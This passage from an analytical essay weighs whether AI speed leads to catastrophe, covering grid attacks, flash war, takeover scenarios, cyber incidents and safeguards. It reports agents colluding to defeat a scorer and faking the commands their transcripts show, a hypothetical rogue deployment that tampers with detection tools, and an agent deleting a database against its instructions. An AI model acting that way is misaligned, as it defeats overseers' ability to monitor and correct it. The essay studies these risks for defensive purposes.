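Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical electricity company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant consults engineering manuals, fault reports and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks reasonable but isn't safe. A tired operator approves it. The change puts more strain on neighbouring systems, while other automated tools pick up the same false information, which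 makes the fault harder to find. Requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because the operator approved the dangerous step. Limiting what the assistant can affect and making its changes easy to reverse would help. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment.

AI could also weaken the protection that comes from variety among systems. A worm uses a fixed method of attack, so it fails on systems that method doesn't fit. AI agents could study each new system and try another method. Several hundred agents might attack several hundred power companies at once, which would take throughput and competence more than serial speed. Nobody has seen this happen. In July 2026 the agents concentrated on one company, and several hundred of them still needed days.

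A long outage would probably require physical damage as well. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test that software can cause such damage, wrecking a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it at the wrong moment. A utility may wait two years or more for a replacement large transformer, so an attacker who destroyed many at once could cause power shortages that software repairs would not end. But the attacker would have to defeat protective devices at many sites, and some of these devices have no network connection. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for months. An attacker therefore needs access and detailed knowledge before launching a fast attack of this kind, and defenders have a chance to notice while the attacker is acquiring them.

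### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, uses the term "flash war" for a military version of the 2010 flash crash. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he worries that autonomous weapons on opposing sides might interact in ways that neither side expected. Each side would keep its programs secret, so neither could test how they behave together. His argument amounts to this chain:

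1. Rival states let automated systems respond to attacks without asking a person.
2. One system mistakes an accident or a harmless manoeuvre for an attack, and responds.
3. The other side's systems answer with at least as much force, and the exchange grows.
4. By the time leaders understand what is happening, the losses have committed them to a war.

The exchange escalates if each response is more forceful than the last, whatever its speed. If every response is 1.5 times as forceful as the one before, ten responses multiply the force by 58. At 0.8 times, the exchange dies down, and the tenth response has about a ninth of the original force. Speed determines whether leaders have time to order a weaker response before the exchange has run its course. If they need ten minutes to step in and the exchange lasts twelve moves, they will be too late if each move takes less than 50 seconds.

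Weapons also have to reach their targets. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres, and a missile flying at a kilometre a second takes 100 seconds. In the table, each move includes only 20 seconds of waiting. That suits ships close together in a narrow strait, or jamming and cyberattacks, but not armies on opposite sides of a continent. For most other forces, leaders would have longer to intervene.

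Scharre points out that no authority can impose a pause on rival states at war, as the exchange did on buyers and sellers for five seconds in May 2010. A state could program its own weapons to pause, but it might hesitate to do so if it expected the enemy to keep firing.

No flash war has happened, so the evidence is indirect. In April 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq falsely detected an incoming missile. Scharre recounts that the commander ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of an American fighter. This shows that people can misjudge what an automated weapon is about to do, but no enemy system was there to fire back.

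Simulations come closer to the interaction Scharre fears. In a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and each turn of the game stood for a day, so the experiment offers evidence about how strongly such systems respond but not how quickly. People playing war games also take risks they might avoid in a real crisis.

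The last step in the argument, from a clash to a major war, is the hardest to defend. Automated weapons may even make such escalation less likely, because a state can lose a machine without losing a life. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at a late stage and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

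The United States, Britain and France also each promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use them. If states keep these promises, a flash war could not become nuclear until a person decided to use nuclear weapons.

But the person making the decision may have little time and bad information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.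 If fast conventional fighting had already destroyed some Soviet radars, he might have found the warning much easier to believe. So even automated weapons with no control over nuclear weapons could make nuclear war more likely, by changing what leaders see and how long they have to think.

The speed this route requires has existed for decades. The route also requires rivals to place armed systems within reach of one another, authorise them to respond and leave them no reliable way to back down. Governments make all of these decisions in peacetime, when they have plenty of time to deliberate.

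### Gaining control before people can organise

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to defeat humanity through superior ability, of which speed is only one part. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they argue that a small intellectual advantage can compound very quickly into a large practical one.

How quickly a group gains strength depends on what its advantage lets it do. A group that gets 5% stronger every month doubles its strength in about 14 months. One that grows by copying software may double in minutes until it runs out of computers, while one that grows by building factories may take a year or more for each doubling. The argument for a very rapid takeover therefore depends on some fast way of gaining physical power, such as the self-building machines in Yudkowsky's protein scenario.

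A slower version does without such machines, because people provide the physical power themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who studied the July incident at OpenAI, sketched it in a blog post in August 2026. In outline:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves that run on an AI company's computers without its knowledge.
2. They tamper with the tools that are supposed to find and remove them.
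3. The company goes on training more capable models, and the rogue agents recruit these too.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively run it and control the development of future systems.
5. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the same systems, which the agents can use to seize power.

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal view, not that of her employer or the other investigators, and the figure describes distance, not the probability of a takeover. She started from the typical publicly known case in early 2026, in which a single agent altered the tests it had to pass or looked up the answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to defeat the scoring. Cotra compared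 the two on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. She thought another jump of the same size might make agents try very hard to keep a rogue deployment going.

Most of these measure what agents are inclined to do rather than what they are able to do. Cotra expected their abilities to advance very quickly as well. She thought that within six months the best agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, but another pointed out that the forecast covered only step 1, and she added an explanation to the post.

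Her readers disagreed about how alarming this was. One listed possible means of takeover, including advanced nanotechnology, a biological weapon, a robot coup and a gradual, willing handover of power by people, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Another doubted that the agents had gone "rogue" in any deep sense, and thought they were trying very hard to complete a task and hiding information or influencing the scorer happened to help. The objection has some merit, since an agent that wants only a high score has no obvious use for a government. But an agent with a long enough task might find that controlling its computers and overseers helps, whatever the task is. A third reader asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or one another. That might have prevented the July attack, but agents can't do a company's daily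 work without connections.

The scenario seems weakest where it requires the agents to stay hidden while the company trains several new generations of models. Each new model would have to side with the existing agents instead of exposing them, and everyone who checks the company's systems would have to miss it. OpenAI's staff did notice the agents' activity in June, though they misjudged it. Cotra had already responded to this kind of reassurance. The July agents were trying to fool only an automated scorer, not human investigators, and she thought they could easily have done more. In about 7% of the transcripts studied, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. These attempts to manipulate the transcripts were small and fairly obvious trials, yet the investigators discovered them only on their second-to-last day.

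If the agents stayed hidden, the scenario could take many months, so they would not need to think much faster than people do. Speed would matter less than motive, secrecy and the kind of judgement that the two paper-writing agents lacked.

A defender of the speed argument can accept that ability comes first and still hold that speed makes able systems more dangerous. Suppose an AI is only as good at planning as a capable government, but 200 times faster. If government officials were meeting the next day, it could spend more than six months of its own time preparing. The extra time would help little if the AI lacked a fact that only the officials knew, but it would let the AI prepare for many more of their possible decisions. If people took weeks to agree that there was a problem, the AI would have years of its own time to work in.

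### Technology that outruns institutions

Some writers expect trouble even if each event happens slowly enough for people to follow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason that AI's total capacity for research is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of human researchers. Because this compares growth rates, humans could still be doing most of the research at first, but if the rates continued, AI would soon be doing nearly all of it.

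They then ask what would happen if the events of the hundred years after 1925 had taken place in only ten. At that pace, the time between the bombing of Hiroshima and the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink from 23 years to a little over two. Governments would have had to learn about the bomb, frighten one another with it and negotiate a treaty within a single US presidential term, while also dealing with dozens of other inventions.

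Scaling history down like this exaggerates the problem in some cases. The Cuban missile crisis would shrink from 13 days to about 31 hours, but its length depended on the speed of ships and the deliberations of two governments, which faster research would not have changed. The thought experiment is more convincing about how many new technologies would arrive each year than about how quickly any one crisis would unfold.

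Laws already lag behind AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered. If technology had been moving ten times faster, it would have changed as much in those 40 months as it would in about 33 years at the actual pace.

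A lag in the law leads to catastrophe only if something very harmful arrives during it, such as a cheap way of making a biological weapon, or if a small group uses AI to take power before anyone has made rules to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss both dangers, along with less familiar problems such as who may claim resources in space. They also consider whether people could leave these problems to wiser AI advisers later, and warn that some of the problems may come before the advisers do and some early decisions may be hard to reverse.

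The least certain premise is the tenfold acceleration. Greenblatt estimated that, as of spring 2026, AI had made even AI research only 15 to 20% faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption is slow, and if new inventions take decades to spread, governments have decades to regulate them. But that delay protects people mainly from technologies that need wide adoption, and less from weapons, which a single laboratory can build.

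Institutions may also be able to act faster than they usually do. In 2008 the US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks within two weeks of the Treasury's request, although in that case the emergency was visible to everyone and the government already knew how to spend money. Officials could use AI to draft rules, analyse evidence and compare thousands of public comments in an afternoon. But where people disagree about what a law should achieve, faster drafting will help only a little, because the time goes into persuading opponents and holding votes. Some of that slowness is deliberate, to give people who would lose from a law a chance to object.

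This makes the institutional route the least dependent on machines thinking at any particular speed, since a tenfold acceleration could come from systems that are fast, numerous or better at research. It is also the only one of the four routes that can lead to catastrophe without a warning event, so people could act too late even if they responded promptly to every event they saw.

### What a panel of experts expected

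Because there is so little direct evidence about any of these routes, researchers have also asked experts for their judgement. The largest recent survey to ask specifically about interacting AI systems is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

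"Multi-agent risks", one of the 24, include conflict and secret cooperation between AI systems, failures that cascade from one system to another, and new security weaknesses, so they overlap with the routes through infrastructure, war and takeover. Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 109 of the 272 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

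Even with such precautions, the average expert gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Multi-agent risk was not among them, so its figure must be between about 5 and 10%. Without new precautions, the experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance. They gave racing between AI developers and the failure of governance, which both bear on the institutional route, roughly 14 to 17% each.

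These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments, using a far higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35% for the same period. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The tournament estimates are more relevant for a reader who thinks of a catastrophe as the end of civilisation.

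The choice of experts could also have pushed the estimates up. Some volunteered, and of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and each rated the dangers in their own speciality. They were experts on AI risk but had no particular record of accurate forecasting. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, lists participants from national governments, universities and large financial firms as well as AI safety institutes, so this was not a panel of campaigners. All gave their final answers eight months before the attack on Hugging Face.

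The experts' disagreements are clearer in their written comments. One worried more about many agents dividing up work and exploiting weaknesses "faster than humans can intervene" than about a sudden leap by a single superhuman system. Another considered multi-agent systems a catalyst for other dangers rather than a danger of their own, and thought ordinary precautions would deal with them. This expert expected controls on each deployed system to limit coordinated cyberattacks, for example, and greater transparency to stop agents from using a private language. That plan is reasonable where one company runs all the agents and can read their messages, but it is harder to carry out when the agents belong to hundreds of companies and no one can see the whole exchange.

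A third expert feared that society would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that it could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Even a working off switch may be useless if turning off the agents would also shut down hospitals and power companies. People would then have to weigh a certain, immediate loss against a harm they didn't yet understand, and they might well take longer to decide than to diagnose the fault.

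## Whether people can keep up with fast systems

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that human response time stays roughly fixed. This is true of a person's reflexes, but an organisation's response time, *R*, has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting.

*R* = *N* + *U* + *D* + *A*

Machines can shorten some of these parts much more than others. Noticing is the easiest to shorten, since software can watch every login on a network and raise an alarm within seconds. Software can also speed up understanding by gathering records and suggesting a cause, though somebody has to judge whether the suggestion is right. Organisations can do much of their deciding in advance by agreeing who may shut down which systems and what warning signs would justify it. Acting may take seconds if it means closing a user's session, or years if it means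 replacing a large power transformer.

### Twenty-eight hours at DIVD

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for software flaws and warns the people affected. On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker broke into DIVD through two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), a Dutch news article, summarises the reconstruction that DIVD published with the security company Merlon. An AI agent took over an administrator's session within 1.3 seconds of the administrator logging in and soon had full control of the server.

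The attacker used ARTEX, a free security-testing program in which an AI model chooses each step. In about 26 hours, the agent wrote 990 scripts, or about one every 95 seconds. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most.

| Part of the response | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (until the alarm) | 15 minutes | 1% |
| Understanding and deciding (until DIVD took action) | 19 hours | 67% |
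| Acting (until all access was closed) | 9 hours | 32% |

The division is approximate. Some reports give 19 minutes for the alarm, and during the last nine hours DIVD's staff were presumably still working out what had happened. DIVD CSIRT, the organisation's incident team, lists the case as open from 22 September, which fits a first response on the afternoon after the break-in.

A perfect alarm would have saved DIVD 15 minutes out of 28 hours. A volunteer with the authority to disconnect the server at the first alarm could have saved nearly all the rest, although the agent would already have hijacked the session. A bank with a night shift would probably have reacted sooner than a volunteer organisation, but OpenAI also lost most of its time in July after the first signs had reached its paid on-call staff.

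The attacker took almost 49,000 email addresses but did not get deep into the network. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), DIVD credits network segmentation (dividing a network into closed-off parts) and its staff's work after detection. Engineers set up segmentation before an attack, so it adds nothing to response time.

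Attacks in Belgium that November also showed the value of such preparation. According to 444.hu's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026), an amateur used an AI model to steal data on 1.2 million residents of Flanders from one supplier's badly protected server. The supplier hadn't encrypted the files or kept its customers' data apart. The same person also attacked more than 50 other organisations. Those that required a second proof of identity at login, restricted which addresses could connect and ran checks on their servers kept the attacker out without having to act faster than the attacker did.

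### Attacks in minutes, repairs in weeks

In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI reported that some attackers using the AI tool ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that in a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over a server in 35 minutes for €2, though the server was running outdated software.

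Security companies have more data, but they also sell the remedies. One of them, CrowdStrike, measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second machine. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* puts the latest average at under 30 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* reports that the average rose from just under two hours in 2017 to nine hours in 2019, largely because ordinary criminals, who were slower, had become much more common. A change in the mix of attackers could also explain some of the recent fall.

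CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* recommends detecting an intruder in one minute, investigating in ten and dealing with the problem in sixty. A team that took the full 71 minutes would have stopped the average intruder of 2017 from moving on to other machines, but would be about 40 minutes too late for one who does so after half an hour. Even then, few organisations came near the target. Companies in an older CrowdStrike survey took an average of 31 hours just to contain an intrusion.

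Repairing known flaws takes far longer. In 2026, Verizon, the American telecommunications company, put the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already using at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. An attacker who needed 35 minutes per server could work through about 1,770 servers one after another in that time. The delay often comes after somebody has written the fix, because each company has to find every affected machine, test the update and schedule its installation. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Agencies may miss that deadline, but it suggests that much of the 43-day delay comes from how organizations prioritize repairs.

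Response times can also get longer during a wave of attacks, because everyone needs the same specialists at once. Legal 500 warns that companies may struggle to get immediate help. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks, which sells such help, that security teams will have to reorganise to handle the work. In the simplest model of a queue, with a single team and cases that vary randomly in timing and length, the average wait is

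*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

times the length of an average case, where *ρ* is the share of the time that the team is busy. If a case takes two days and the team is busy 80% of the time, a new client waits eight days. At 95%, the client waits 38 days. Real firms have several teams and take urgent cases first, but they too slow down sharply as they approach full capacity. The fourth premise may therefore be too optimistic about response time in a large emergency.

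### Circuit breakers and rate limits

A circuit breaker takes people out of the first three parts of the response. People set a limit in calm conditions, and a machine stops the system if the system crosses it. American regulators extended this approach to the whole stock market after the crash of May 2010.

Since 2013 each share has had a permitted price range around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price sticks at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule covers the whole market. All exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. (The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon.)

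The market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the rule had worked as intended, though the exchanges were judging their own rule. The halts couldn't remove the reason for selling, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down despite a halt soon after the opening.

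Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and funds 1,278 times. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, dealers couldn't tell what the fund was worth, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings. China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a rule that paused the market after a 5% fall and closed it after 7%. The limits were so close together that the pause gave investors a reason to sell before the market shut. On 7 January, the fourth trading day under the rule, the market was open for less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

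A rate limit caps how many actions a system can take per minute. The harm done before people respond then cannot exceed the cap times the response time times the harm per action. Knight Capital lost $460 million when its servers made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A cap of 1,000 trades a minute would have allowed only 45,000 trades, even if staff had taken just as long to respond, and at the same average loss those would have cost about $5 million. But a cap low enough to prevent harm may also interfere with ordinary business, and a rate limit offers little protection when a single action can be disastrous.

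The main difficulty in applying either device to AI agents is deciding what to measure. A market has a public price that a rule can refer to, but nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous an agent's behaviour is. Counts of messages or failed logins can rise for innocent reasons, and an agent can do harm without raising them. People also have to use the time a halt gives them. OpenAI had about three days to study its agents' messages while its software store was offline in July 2026, and then restarted the tests.

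### Automated defence

Defenders can use fast systems too. WATTBA suggests that an agent could have investigated DIVD's alarm at night, closed the suspicious session and woken the administrator with a clear report. It expects defenders to have an advantage in such a contest because they know their own networks. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a more neutral assessment, describing AI as speeding up both attack and defence, according to *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* by Darktrace, which sells automated defence.

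There is a good argument that defenders could gain the advantage over attackers in the long run. A software company can find and fix flaws in its own code before it releases a program and attackers can use them. That work is mostly reading and testing code, so AI should speed it up a great deal.

Responding to an attack is harder to speed up. By Amdahl's law, equally fast AI speeds up two sides equally only if thinking takes up the same share of their work. Suppose thinking takes up 95% of an attacker's work but half of a defender's, because the defender also has to get approvals, test updates and keep services running. If both think 50 times faster, the attacker works about 14 times as fast and the defender about twice as fast.

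The available measurements suggest a larger speedup for attackers than for defenders. SANS, a security training company, estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and spread through networks about 47 times faster than people do. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports on a test by the security company Stellar Cyber of a program that sorts alarms for human analysts. Over 124 days, the program closed 8,047 alarms as false and passed 1,875 on as real threats. Saving 19 minutes in every hour makes an analyst about 1.5 times faster. Both companies have something to sell, and the two numbers measure different things, so their ratio means little. But a program that only sorts alarms leaves most of the response as slow as before.

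Letting the program act as well would save more time, but its mistakes would be more serious. Stellar Cyber's program agreed with human analysts 99.7% of the time. Suppose a company gets 100,000 alarms a year, ten of them from real attacks, and a program wrongly shuts something down in response to 0.3% of the rest. It would interrupt the company's own work about 300 times a year to stop ten attacks. Attackers can tolerate far more errors, since a failed attempt usually wastes only a little computing. Stellar Cyber still has a person review the program's decisions, because one missed attack could be disastrous.

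Defensive software also needs wide access to the machines it protects, which makes its faults dangerous. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 spread quickly because customers had arranged to receive such updates without delay.

### Asking a person before irreversible steps

A compromise is to let machines act on their own where people can undo the result, and to require human approval where they can't. For example, a program could close an employee's session without approval, because an innocent employee can log in again, but it would need approval to delete the only copy of a database, which nobody could restore.

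Security Magazine describes an AI agent that deleted a company's database while trying to fix a mismatch in login details, although its instructions forbade destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The agent later wrote that it should have asked first. Its account of its reasons may not be accurate, but the incident shows that telling an agent to ask is a weaker safeguard than blocking deletions until somebody approves them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre seems to take a similar view, since its guidance on agents, according to Darktrace's summary, focuses more on permissions, monitoring and containment than on how the models behave.

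Companies sometimes require human approval for the wrong actions. Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer that had set its defensive software to wait for a person's approval before acting. An infection attempt came in the early hours of the morning. Darktrace claims that the software would have prevented the infection if the customer had let it act alone, though the company has an interest in saying so. Blocking a suspicious connection is usually easy to reverse, so the risk of blocking one by mistake was smaller than the risk of waiting for approval.

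Even well-placed approvals take time, and they take up a larger share of the job as machines get faster. If an agent carries out 1,000 actions at ten seconds each, and a manager takes half an hour to approve each of the ten that need approval, the agent works for 2 hours and 47 minutes and waits for 5 hours. Approving all 1,000 actions would take about three weeks. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it works for 17 minutes and still waits for 5 hours, so approval takes up 95% of the job. A company that has just paid for the faster agent will be tempted to drop the approvals or let the manager approve actions without checking them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes without any review had already almost tripled.

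It also isn't always obvious which steps are irreversible. Copying a file doesn't change the original, but once a thief has copied 49,000 email addresses, DIVD can't make them secret again. A company could cancel any one of a hundred small purchases, but together they may commit it to a supplier. Somebody has to list the protected actions in advance and will leave some out. The rule also restrains only people who choose to follow it, since an attacker's agent has no reason to ask for approval.

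Some approvals are slow because people don't know whom to ask. Tim Burke, who runs a company that manages IT systems for others, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that organisations should decide beforehand who has the authority to isolate machines and restrict accounts. He would spend the first hour on containment while the team works out what happened. People usually try to understand a problem before acting, but acting first is sensible when the action is easy to undo. A hospital would need to be more careful about disconnecting the computers in its operating theatres.

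### Slowing AI development

Other proposals would give people more time by slowing the arrival of more capable systems. In 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for this. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. That step is also the least disruptive, since a company can keep training models while the evaluators work.

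Slower development would help most where technology changes faster than institutions can adapt, though it would do nothing about an attack already under way. The European Union's AI Act came into force about 40 months after the Commission proposed it. If AI progressed at half the speed, it would change only as much in those 40 months as it now does in 20. Companies could also use the time to learn from one generation of models before building the next, as OpenAI might have done with the signs it saw in June. But extra time is valuable only if people use it, and it is not encouraging that companies take 43 days to repair flaws already under attack.

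Opponents of a slowdown can point out that many of the dangerous tools already exist. The attacker at DIVD used a free program, and the one in Flanders used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that imposed few restrictions. Slowing the most advanced laboratories would not remove either tool from circulation, and it could delay models that might find and repair flaws before attackers find them. It would also delay medical research and other benefits. An agreement among the leading companies might also protect them from new competitors, so outsiders have reason to look carefully at who proposes it.

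The most politically influential objection is that if one country slows down, a rival may overtake it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Trump made that promise in September. An earlier attempt to slow AI development suggests that a request alone achieves little. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies carried on.

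### Who gains by removing the delay

Companies may drop human approval even if they would all prefer to keep it, just as laboratory heads may carry on even if they would all prefer to slow down. Suppose two firms both require human approval. Either could drop it, work faster and take $5 million of business from the other. Doing so would add a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million, but the firm would pay only a fifth of the damage. It would therefore gain $5 million at an expected cost of $2 million. The other firm then does the same and wins its business back. Each firm now has an extra expected loss of $2 million and no extra business, while everyone else bears an expected loss of $16 million.

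Share trading offers some evidence of a race like this. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied the brief moments when the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index have inconsistent prices. A trader can make a nearly certain profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. Between 2005 and 2011, these moments typically shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same. Traders had spent heavily on speed, and the main effect was that only faster traders could collect the money. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders and matching them at fixed intervals, such as once a second, so that arriving a millisecond early would seldom matter.

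A deliberately slower service can survive competition. The American stock exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds to protect its customers from faster traders, and it has stayed in business with a small share of the market. But IEX's delay benefits its own customers, while a company that makes its AI agents wait for approval mainly protects people who aren't paying for the service.

Shared rules can remove the advantage if they cover all the important competitors, somebody can detect violations, and the penalty is large enough. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules, but traders could send their orders to exchanges that hadn't slowed. The later halts apply to every American exchange at once, so none can win business by staying open. In the example of the two firms, dropping approval brings a net gain of $3 million. If inspectors catch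 one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $12 million to make dropping approval unprofitable.

Regulators can see within seconds whether an exchange has stopped trading. It is much harder to check whether a company's managers read what they approve, and an outside evaluator might have to sit with them to find out. To check compliance with an agreement on the pace of AI development, inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, which are difficult to hide. They would find it harder to detect a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. If the agreement were between rival countries, no court could collect a fine from a country that broke it.
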